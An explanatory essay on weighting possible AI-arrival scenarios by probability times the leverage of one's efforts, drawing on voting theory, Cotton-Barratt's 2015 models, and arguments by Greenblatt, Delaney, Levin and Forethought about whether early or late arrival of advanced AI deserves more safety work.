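# Weighting AI scenarios by how much one's efforts matter in them

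## What it means to weight scenarios by leverage

People who work on the risks of advanced AI have to plan without knowing when it will arrive or how hard it will be to make safe, and the best plan depends on both. Work that would help greatly if advanced AI came in two years may be nearly useless if it came in twenty, and vice versa. Leverage weighting is one way to choose a plan. The planner weights each possible future by its probability times the difference her efforts would make in it. A future she thinks unlikely can therefore get most of her attention if her work would matter sufficiently more there than in likelier futures.

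A *scenario* here is one of a set of mutually exclusive ways AI development could go. *Timelines* are a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated level, and people call them short when most of the probability falls within the next few years. The level matters as much as the date. *Transformative AI* is AI able to change civilisation. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suggests several marks of it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, such as being able to take over from humanity if misaligned, or having doubled the global rate of technological progress. *Full automation of AI R&D* is a narrower milestone, the point at which AI systems do all the research that produces better AI systems.

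*Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend, and *alignment difficulty* is how much of that work very capable systems will need. *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining control of the future against human wishes.

*Leverage* is how much a given effort changes the value of the outcome if a given scenario is the real one. A common source of leverage is *neglectedness*, because one more contribution tends to achieve more when few others will work on a problem. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates leverage from probability in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note compares the leverage of scenarios in which AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and leaves open which is most likely.

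### The formula and an example

Suppose a planner has listed her scenarios and given each a probability *p(s)*, so that the probabilities sum to one. For an action *a*, let *Δ(a, s)* be the value of the outcome in scenario *s* if she takes the action, minus its value if she does not. The expected impact of the action is then

EI(a) = Σ p(s) × Δ(a, s)

with the sum running over all the scenarios. She works this out for each action open to her and takes the one with the highest total. Each product in the sum is the leverage weight of one scenario for one action, so a scenario has no weight of its own that holds for every project and every person.

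Because Δ is a difference, a terrible scenario gets no weight if nothing she does would help, and a scenario that goes well without her gets none either. This is why some writers expect influence to be greatest where success is in doubt.

In a hypothetical example, advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. A project would lower the chance of AI takeover by 3 percentage points if AI arrives early, when few others are ready, and by 0.5 points if it arrives late.

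- Early arrival: 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 points
- Late arrival: 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.4 points

The project's expected impact is 1.0 point, and 60% of that comes from early arrival, which the planner thinks is a quarter as likely as late arrival. Early arrival therefore carries more weight only if leverage there is more than four times as high, and here it is six times as high. If the project cut early risk by only 2 points, each scenario would contribute 0.4 points.

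This arithmetic treats a point of risk as worth the same in both scenarios, and it may not be. Forethought splits impact on the long-term future into two kinds. *Takeover impact* is the cut in takeover risk multiplied by the value the future would have if there were no takeover. *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in that value, for instance from preventing a coup carried out with AI, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover in the first place. If *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *V* the value of the future in that case, an effort that only lowers risk adds ΔP × V, and one that only improves the future adds P × ΔV. (For an effort that does both, the second term uses the new, higher *P*.)

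So the planner in the example needs a value for *V* in each scenario. If a future without takeover were worth 1.5 times as much after late arrival as after early arrival, the late product would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 and the two scenarios would carry equal weight. Forethought roughly estimates that such a future would be 30 to 50% more valuable with automation by 2035 than by 2027, which puts a factor of 1.5 at the top of that range, though its researchers say that a slightly different model could reverse the order.

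### Three planning rules that people confuse

Leverage weighting falls between two simpler rules: planning for the most likely scenario, and *conditioning* on the scenario with the most leverage, which means planning as if it were certain. Three invented projects, with the same 20% and 80% as before, show how the three rules differ. The figures are percentage points of takeover risk removed.

| Project | If arrival is early (20%) | If arrival is late (80%) | Expected impact |
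| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow build | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Someone who plans for the likeliest scenario looks only at the late column and picks the slow build, while someone who conditions on early arrival looks only at the early column and picks the sprint. Someone who weights by leverage uses both columns and picks the mixed project, which is the best overall even though it isn't the best in either scenario.

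Planning only for the most likely scenario is a poor strategy when the probabilities are spread out. Ord illustrates this with a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, held earlier in 2026. It implied a 28% chance of transformative AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. A planner who assumed the next term, the most likely one, would be wrong about two times in three, and would have neither hedged against early arrival nor started work that would take longer to become useful. Ord also compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

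Conditioning is harder to tell apart from leverage weighting, because the two can recommend the same thing. Raise the sprint's early figure from 4 to 5.5 and its expected impact becomes 1.1, so the leverage weighter now picks it as well. She has concentrated on an unlikely scenario without ever treating it as certain. The difference shows when the sprint has a cost elsewhere. Suppose it burns money and goodwill that the field would have needed later, and so adds 0.5 points of risk if arrival is late. Its expected impact falls to 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the leverage weighter goes back to the mixed project. The person who conditioned on early arrival never looks at the column where the damage is. (Conditioning has critics on other grounds too, who hold that one should plan in the world one expects.)

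In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the forecasts of November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects conditioning on either short or long timelines. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the decisive events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they do not. Ord makes a similar argument in an interview with Wiblin (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He does not object to a person specialising in one time horizon, but thinks it is a mistake to act as though that horizon were certain and to let everyone else make the same bet.

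### Why the weights are not beliefs

The planner in the two-scenario example puts 60% of her weight on early arrival but still believes it is 20% likely. If somebody asks her for a forecast or offers her a bet on the date, she should use 20%.

The 60% is the probability that advanced AI arrives early given that her project turns out to be decisive, which is different from the overall probability that it arrives early. If the project never causes a takeover, cutting takeover risk by 3 percentage points means having a 3% chance of being decisive, that is, of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. Her two products are therefore the chance that arrival is early and her project is decisive (0.6%) and the chance that arrival is late and her project is decisive (0.4%). Dividing the first by their sum gives 60%.

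Much of the apparent disagreement about dates may come from confusing these questions. Ord thinks that many people who talk about AI transforming the world within a few years don't expect it to happen that soon, but mention it because it would matter so much and has a decent chance of happening. People with more conservative views reply that ten or twenty years is more likely, which is a claim only about probability. Both groups can be right, and on Ord's own distribution both are. It is also consistent to accept Ord's case for a wide spread of dates and still think that most people should focus on short timelines, as one reader did in the LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines*.

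The same distinction explains why leverage weights should stay out of private plans such as pensions. The 60% weight on early arrival came from one project's effect on takeover risk, whereas a pension pays off if the saver grows old in a world where savings still buy things. Suppose, for simplicity, that her savings would be useless after early arrival and useful after late arrival. On her beliefs, the pension has an 80% chance of being useful. If she used her planning weights, she would put that chance at 40% and undervalue the pension by half. The expected-impact formula still applies, but she should use her actual probabilities and the difference that *saving* makes in each scenario. That difference is largest after late arrival, the scenario she gives less weight when planning her work.

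### The precedent in voting theory

Political scientists already had a version of this reasoning. A single vote can change the result of an election only if the other votes are within one vote of a tie, so a voter who wants to affect the result should ask what is likely to be true in that case. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) applies this reasoning to a voter who knows less than some of the others.

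Their example has two candidates, the status quo and an alternative. Every voter prefers the alternative if it would be cheap to carry out and the status quo if it would be expensive. Uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that the cost is high. At least one voter knows the true cost, but nobody knows how many do.

Suppose that all the uninformed voters vote for the status quo because they think there is a 0.9 probability that the cost is high. If the cost is high, the informed voters do the same, the status quo wins unanimously, and no single vote matters. If the cost is low, the informed voters back the alternative and the race may be close. An uninformed voter can therefore change the result only when the cost is low, and in that case she wants the alternative to win. So she should vote for the alternative, even though she thinks it is probably worse. But if every uninformed voter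 reasoned this way and switched, each would then want to vote for the status quo again. She does better to abstain and leave the decision to the informed voters than to vote for either candidate, even when voting is no burden.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer took the idea from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease based on private estimates, the winner is the one whose estimate was highest, and probably too high. A sensible bidder works out what must be true if its bid is the highest, and bids less.

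Fey and Kim (2000) later addressed an error in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996) in a comment on the paper, but the example doesn't depend on the paper's theorems, and a reader can check it by hand. People also seem able to reason this way in practice. In the experiment reported in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, voters acted as if they were aware of the curse rather than simply following their prior opinion.

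The central calculation applies unchanged to AI planning. The voter weights the possibility that the cost is low by its probability times her leverage, which is the chance that her vote is decisive if the cost is low. She votes or abstains with the decisive case in mind, but she still believes the cost is probably high.

Other parts of the precedent fit less well. When the uninformed all vote for the status quo, a vote has no effect if the cost is high, so all the weight belongs on one state and conditioning on that state is exactly right. An AI safety project usually has some effect in several scenarios, so conditioning on one of them discards information. The decisive-case reading also suits takeover, which either happens or does not, better than it suits gradual improvements to the future. Similarly, *Voting as Communicating* finds that the usual reasoning from the decisive vote no longer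 applies in elections where each vote slightly shifts the winner's policy.

The advice to abstain does not transfer either, because it relies on somebody in the electorate knowing the cost, and nobody knows when transformative AI will come. A planner also has to guess her own leverage, whereas a voter in the model can calculate her chance of being decisive from the known make-up of the electorate.

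### How far forecasts disagree

At the end of 2026, forecasters also disagree about the probabilities. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main new evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that OpenAI found only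 a small speed-up on a similar measure of its own models. Mowshowitz gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100, and he told Wiblin in July that he could not rule out nine months. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year period, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a median of 2050 in June, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's later date partly reflects its definition of AGI, which must beat top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a human. Track records do not resolve the disagreement. Todd (2026), in *Recent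 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of progress more than AI experts did, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's performance on real research tasks inside companies lags far behind the influential forecasts.

The less likely a planner thinks early arrival is, the more leverage the early scenario needs to carry most of the weight. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, the same figure as in the two-scenario example, so for him the early scenario needs more than four times the leverage of the later ones. At 5%, it would need more than nineteen times. A planner who puts early arrival above 50%, as the AI Futures forecasters do for their own milestone in 2027, would give the early scenario most of the weight unless the later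 ones had enough extra leverage to offset their lower probability.

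## The case for concentrating on early arrival of advanced AI

Several writers on AI risk argue that early arrival deserves much more effort than its probability alone would justify. Their main reason is that if AI arrives early, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's work makes more of a difference.

### Diminishing returns

The argument predates the recent shift toward earlier forecasts of advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made it in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By his account, almost everyone then thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon. He used "soon" to mean roughly human-level general AI within 20 years, and "later" to mean 20 to 70 years away. He left out arrival more than 70 years away because present work probably matters less in those scenarios.

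Only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon. If it comes later, they will share the work with everyone who joins in the meantime, in a richer world that may also be paying more attention. This difference matters only if some years of research are worth more than others. Cotton-Barratt argues that they are, because nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten.

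Suppose that making AI safe could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. There are four steps, so completing each one adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 researcher-years, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000, so an average researcher-year in the second stretch does a tenth as much good. In general, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so one more researcher-year adds an amount inversely proportional to that total.

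Cotton-Barratt's first model combines this with the probability of each scenario and with what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that people have a better idea of what will be useful for a problem that is close. With S for soon and L for later,

value of S work ÷ value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant present work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total work people will have put into the problem by the time they need the solution. Researchers at the institute gave him their guesses. The last row of the table belongs to his second model.

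| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the soon problem does about three times as much good as one on the later problem, even though AI is between four and five times as likely to come later. Most of this advantage comes from the difference in total work. With the other two ratios at their medians, work on the soon problem does more good whenever the later problem will get more than about three times as much total work.

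The first model leaves out an important effect of working now, which is that it can draw other people in. In his second model, Cotton-Barratt goes to the other extreme and assumes that the work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. If someone adds 1% to the total today, the total is still 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that is. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same at any date, so the date of the deadline doesn't affect the comparison. Adding 1% takes less work on the problem that has had less work so far. The ratio becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where *h* is the work done so far, and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the later problem is now about one and a half times as valuable.

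Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and he thought the second favoured later work too strongly. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that the models weakly support giving more attention to AI that comes soon.

The guesses varied too widely to support a firmer conclusion. Using the estimate least favourable to work aimed at early arrival for every term of the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, while using the most favourable gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the advice, and that the result depended heavily on assuming logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra unit of work were inversely proportional to the square root of the total work, rather than to the total itself, a tenfold difference in work would count for only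 a factor of 3.2, and the first model's answer would drop from 3.3 to about 1.

He also expected too little work on early arrival because people hate looking silly. Someone who gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will most likely seem, in hindsight, to have wasted their time. He noted that people also prefer close, concrete problems, which could lead to too much work on early arrival, but he thought fear of embarrassment probably had the stronger effect.

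Forecasts have changed a lot since 2015. His "soon" window ends in 2035, and Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 put 63% of the probability before early 2033. A planner today can reuse the model's form to compare the next few years with the decade or two after them, but needs new numbers.

### Why leverage might be higher in early scenarios

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, restated the case in a March 2026 reply to Ord. He accepted Ord's broad timelines but still wanted most people, or at least most of the field's quality-adjusted labour, to focus on short timelines.

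Neglectedness is his first reason, as it was Cotton-Barratt's. A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be over the shorter periods that people now argue about. Compare AI that arrives in three years with AI that arrives in ten, and count only the work still to come. If the yearly amount of safety work stays constant, the later problem gets 3.3 times as much in total. If it doubles every two years, the later problem gets about 17 times as much. Under logarithmic returns those are also the ratios of leverage, before any adjustment for work already done, which would shrink them. (Whether early arrival is still neglected, now that so many people in the field talk about it, is in dispute.)

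Greenblatt also thinks work on early arrival is easier to target, because less will have changed by then. If powerful AI comes within two or three years, people can already make a good guess at which companies will build it, with which methods, and under which governments. A technique for checking the written reasoning of today's language models will help if the dangerous system descends from those models, but may be useless if somebody builds it another way. Ord's own argument for broad timelines supports this point, since he observes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

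Greenblatt's third reason is that early arrival is more dangerous, and greater danger gives most kinds of work more leverage. Suppose a safety measure removes a tenth of the takeover risk. If the risk is 40% after early arrival and 10% after late arrival, the measure lowers it by 4 percentage points in the first case and 1 point in the second. He says this step is sensitive to his views about the level of risk and which interventions are best. It also can't hold at every level of risk, since a project may not help much where disaster is close to certain.

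Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, makes a related argument that he calls firefighting. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall will probably expect most of the danger to be in unusually early scenarios. If a planner gives early arrival a 20% chance with a 20% risk of takeover, and late arrival an 80% chance with a 2% risk, early arrival contributes 4 percentage points of her total risk and late arrival 1.6, so 71% of the danger is in the early scenario. For a pessimist with the same timelines who puts the two risks at 90% and 60%, the early share is only 27%, which is why Delaney limits the argument to people with a fairly low estimate of the overall risk. Even for them, the concentration of danger in the early scenario gives their efforts more leverage there only if work can remove a similar share of the danger in each scenario.

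Treating danger and neglect as separate reasons to focus on early arrival risks counting the same fact twice. Early arrival is dangerous partly because people will have done so little to prepare for it, and that lack of preparation also makes it neglected. A planner who multiplies a factor of three for neglect by a factor of four for danger has probably overstated her leverage. Greenblatt doesn't multiply anything, but anyone who turns his list into a number has to decide how much the items overlap.

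The last item on his list is that he expects people to think better about a near, specific problem than about a distant, vague one, mostly because it helps them avoid some biases. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure it. It is also in tension with Cotton-Barratt's remark about the appeal of close and concrete problems. If people find early scenarios easier to think about, they may do better work on them, but they may also choose them for that reason when other work would do more good.

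### How much the case depends on probability

Greenblatt's case rests on a substantial chance of early arrival. In his reply to Ord, he put the chance of full automation of AI R&D at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If "early" means within two and a half years, the early scenario gets most of the weight when leverage is more than three times as high there as in later scenarios. If it means within five years, any advantage in leverage is enough. Greenblatt grants that experts disagree and that the arguments for his view are not clear-cut, but he doesn't think deferring to other experts would push his dates much later.

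Greenblatt's own forecast has changed considerably. At the start of 2025, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at around 25%. Later that year, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged very short timelines roughly half as likely as before. By spring 2026, he had raised his estimate for the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. To outweigh later arrival, the early scenario needs almost six times as much leverage at 15%, and a little over twice as much at 30%. A planner who followed his forecasts and kept her estimate of leverage fixed could therefore have switched to early arrival, away from it and back in about fifteen months.

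He made the latest change partly because AI systems had completed software projects that would take people months or years, when a machine could easily check the results. He adds that little current AI research is like that, that the systems still show poor judgement, and that his guesses are unstable. Wiblin (2026) has a similar reservation in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Writing software takes up a shrinking part of the working day at AI companies, and he thinks AI could lag for many years on the messier parts of research.

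### Whether early work keeps its value if AI comes late

In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones without doing much harm there, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to short ones. This difference may matter as much as the leverage.

Suppose advanced AI has a 25% chance of arriving early. One project cuts takeover risk by 3 percentage points if AI comes early, and another cuts it by 1.5 points if AI comes late. If each project helps only in its own scenario, the expected reduction is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points for the early project and 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 points for the late one, so the late project is better even though it cuts risk by half as much in its scenario. But if the early project also achieves half as much as the late project when AI comes late, its expected reduction rises to 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.75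 ≈ 1.3 points, and it becomes the better project. If it achieved only a third as much, the two would be equal.

How well work transfers between timelines depends on the kind of work. Delaney expects policy work inside AI companies to matter even on very short timelines, and work with the US government to matter on nearly all timelines. He thinks policy work in China and in middle-sized powers will matter on medium and longer timelines, and that building a career or a community needs medium to long ones. Of these, US government policy is the natural choice for somebody who wants to prepare for early arrival but do work that would still be useful if AI arrives later. Greenblatt's claim is weakest for work that uses up money or goodwill that people will need later. He agrees that anyone working on short timelines should consider these losses, but believes they are usually small.

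Delaney adds that someone who prepares for early arrival can change course if evidence shows that AI is progressing slowly, because she will still have time to make a new plan, whereas someone who prepares for late arrival and then finds that AI is coming next year will not. He makes an exception for work that needs many years in sequence, such as building a research community, which nobody can do in the final eighteen months. Waiting to see how fast AI progresses can leave too little time for such work.

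The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously has two premises: much of the work should go towards improving a future without takeover, and that work has more leverage when AI arrives late. If both are true, the case for concentrating on early arrival is weaker. Forethought argues along these lines. Greenblatt doesn't currently accept either premise but says he is very unsure.

### How far to shift a plan

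Delaney also gives reasons to focus on later arrival. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years than they have now. Some achievements, such as international agreements, may need many sequential steps. The present US administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI. A person who thinks disaster very likely might do more good in the slower scenarios, where success is more likely. More time to prepare may make the best futures easier to reach, although he notes that a longer race might also improve the odds of an autocracy leading AI development.

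He finds the reasons for acting on shorter timelines a bit stronger, and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. A straight line between Greenblatt's 25% and 50% dates puts this in early 2029, while a line between Ord's 20% date and his median puts it in about 2033. They are forecasting different milestones, so only part of the gap is disagreement, but people following the rule would still plan for different years.

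If a planner multiplies her probabilities by leverage and aims at the median of the weighted distribution, the advice implies that leverage in the earliest 30% of her scenarios averages about 2.3 times the leverage in the rest. Those scenarios must carry half the weight for the weighted median to fall at her original 30th percentile, which requires a leverage ratio of 70/30. This advantage is much smaller than the factor of 15 that nearsightedness and total work together gave in Cotton-Barratt's first model, though the periods compared are different.

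Delaney calls the rule very simplistic. He grants that in theory one should weight all timelines by leverage, and says different people should specialise. He argues that staff at leading AI companies and officials in key government posts should focus on earlier dates than the rule gives, and school students on later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

### A master's degree as a test case

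Trevor Levin, who works on US AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, argues in *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post for its newsletter *Multiplier*, that people give too much attention to when AI will reach some capability. He says a plan should depend on when people will make the most important decisions, many of which fall in the years before or after any milestone. Levin reports a conversation in which Greenblatt endorsed dividing importance roughly as follows: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

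Levin then adjusts for leverage for the same reasons Greenblatt gives, neglectedness and easier targeting. He multiplies the first period by 3, leaves the two middle periods alone and multiplies the last by 1/3. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Dividing each by their total, 103.3, gives about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. He calls the result "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage", or DIAL.

Levin gives the example of a person who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. He assumes that the degree would make her 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that, and that her yearly impact is otherwise constant. If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years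 at 1.4 times the impact.

With the unadjusted importance figures, the degree is the better choice. She gives up the 15 points of importance that fall before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, which is 18. With the adjusted figures, she would give up about 44 points to gain about 17, so she should take the job. Levin compares taking the job to arriving at a fire immediately but with a weaker hose.

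The table repeats the calculation with milder multipliers, 1.5 for the first period and 2/3 for the last. The final column shows how much the degree would have to raise her later impact to break even.

| Multipliers, first and last period | Adjusted importance of the four periods | Loss from studying | Gain from the degree | Boost needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15, 25, 20, 40% | 15 | 18 | 33% |
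| 1.5 and 2/3 | 24, 27, 21, 28% | 24 | 19 | 50% |
| 3 and 1/3 | 44, 24, 19, 13% | 44 | 17 | 100% |

Giving work before 2029 slightly more weight is enough to change the advice. Before rescaling, the loss is 15 times the early multiplier and the gain is always 18, so the degree stops being worthwhile once that multiplier passes 1.2. The multiplier for the last period doesn't affect the decision, because the degree makes no difference by then. If the degree raised her later impact by 60% instead of 40%, she should take it under the milder multipliers but skip it under Levin's.

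The case for *concentrating* on the earliest period is much less robust. That period has nearly half of the adjusted importance under Levin's multipliers but 24% under the milder ones, less than either 2029–2032 or the years after 2036. Under the milder multipliers, someone choosing a research topic would have no reason to treat it as the main scenario.

Levin says the multipliers are quite possibly totally wrong. He adapted them crudely from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving. He thinks the arguments for a larger ratio are about as good as those for a smaller one, which is a reason to take the middle of the table as seriously as the bottom.

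His reasons for the factor of three also concern only worlds in which powerful AI comes before 2029, while the 15% covers important decisions that people will make before 2029 in any world. If AI comes in 2040, a year of work in 2027 is a small part of a large total, so scarcity gives it no extra value. Multiplying the whole 15% by three therefore probably gives the period before 2029 too much weight. This weakens the 44% more than the advice about the degree, which needs only a small early advantage.

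The assumption of constant impact matters more for the degree. Many people in entry-level jobs become more influential with age, as Delaney points out. If her impact would grow over the decade anyway, a 40% boost to the later years is worth more than Levin calculated. If she would be twice as effective from 2029 onwards, with or without the degree, the unadjusted gain doubles from 18 to 36, and she should skip the degree only if the early multiplier exceeds 2.4.

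Levin leaves open that some people should take a master's degree. He regards it as a fairly flexible investment because it is still useful if AI does not come before 2029, whereas people doing research aimed at a distant scenario have to guess what AI development will look like by then. He is also unsure whether the AI safety field's current division of effort is far from his adjusted shares, so accepting his weights doesn't by itself mean that more people should shift their work to the earliest period.

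## The case that later arrival offers as much leverage or more

People who argue for concentrating on early arrival mostly compare how much risk an effort would remove in each scenario. In Forethought's note on short timelines, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor agree that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous. But they think a planner should also consider how much people could build up before a later arrival, and how good the future would be if people prevented a takeover. Toby Ord adds that some of the most valuable projects take five years or more to produce their benefits, and that there will probably be time for them before AI arrives.

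### Three dates and three different worlds

MacAskill and Taylor's scenarios differ in more than when AI R&D becomes fully automated. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have done it. Better software will drive most of the progress that follows, which may be fast enough to give one company or government a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to let it dominate everyone else. The rest of the world will look much as it does now, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI. People in AI safety will have plenty of money from their investments in AI companies but too little time to spend most of it well.

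By 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but China might, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments and businesses will have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation will probably be slower than in the earlier scenarios, which could leave time to use large numbers of human-level AI systems for safety work.

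Some kinds of work suit one date much better than another. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if automation comes by 2027. Outreach to school students, support for politicians in junior offices and efforts to build an AI safety community in China all need more time.

### What a future without takeover is worth

Takeover impact depends partly on how valuable a future without takeover would be. MacAskill and Taylor each roughly estimated that value for each of the three dates, on a scale from 0 (takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). They assumed that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best one, and that reaching such a future requires clearing four obstacles. Each percentage below is the chance of clearing one obstacle, given that there is no takeover and the obstacles above it have been cleared.

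| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
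| Value they list | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

They set a fifth term, the chance of a near-best future if all this goes well, to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies.

*Concentration of power* means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining the advantage, and a 50% risk of concentration of power if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2035, she lowers the American coup risk to 10%, because slower progress gives institutions time to react, but she raises China's chance of a decisive advantage to 30%, and to 50%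 for 2045. MacAskill also puts the risk of concentration of power at 50% if China leads, compared with 10 to 20% if the United States does.

The 50% risk that Taylor assigns to a Chinese lead has a large effect on the late scenario. If she had put it at 20%, her inputs would give about 79%, 89% and 88% for the three dates, and 2045 would do almost as well as 2035 on this term.

*Other catastrophes* are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. A later date means more years with AI that is powerful enough to make these more likely but not yet able to prevent them. Both put the risk at 5% or less throughout, so this term hardly affects the result.

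*Good enough values* means that enough of the people with power start from values that would lead them to a near-best future if they reflected well. Taylor and MacAskill both give their highest estimates for 2035. If AI comes by 2027, Taylor worries that people will hastily commit the future to values that are not quite right. If it comes by 2045, both worry about a Chinese lead. MacAskill's estimates are much lower than Taylor's, partly because he takes seriously the possibility that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would have good enough values.

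The last term covers two kinds of failure. People might settle their values too early, suppress important ideas or adopt harmful ones that spread well. Or groups with different values might fail to reach bargains that suit them all. Both authors think an open society helps, though MacAskill is particularly unsure about this. He credits Taylor with the idea that AI-made propaganda might become so effective that only state control of information could protect people from it, which would count in favour of a Chinese lead.

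Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 she lists. The 2035 future is worth 93% more than the 2045 one using her listed values, and 75% more using the products. For MacAskill, the gap is 58% using the listed values and 62% using the products, so the ranking stays the same in both cases.

The listed values Forethought uses to compare 2027 with 2035 make the 2035 future worth 29% more on Taylor's estimates and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she could cut it there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's estimates, or 1.54 points on MacAskill's.

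Most of this advantage comes from the last two obstacles. If the terms for those obstacles were the same in 2027 as in 2035, the 2035 future would be worth only 4% more on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for both terms "illegible guesses". She and MacAskill first expected later futures to be more valuable, because early ones look so chaotic, but became less sure after considering how much a later date helps China. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. They regard the numbers as secondary to their main point, which is that one needs to consider the value of the future at all.

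### Whether resources grow faster than the field

The other half of takeover impact is how much the efforts reduce the risk. Later arrival helps here because resources compound. Donors can invest their money, researchers can train more researchers, and old findings can guide new work. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

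More time also makes money easier to spend, because funders can launch organisations and train people for them. If progress after automation is slow, funders may be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as she can afford, without recruiting anyone.

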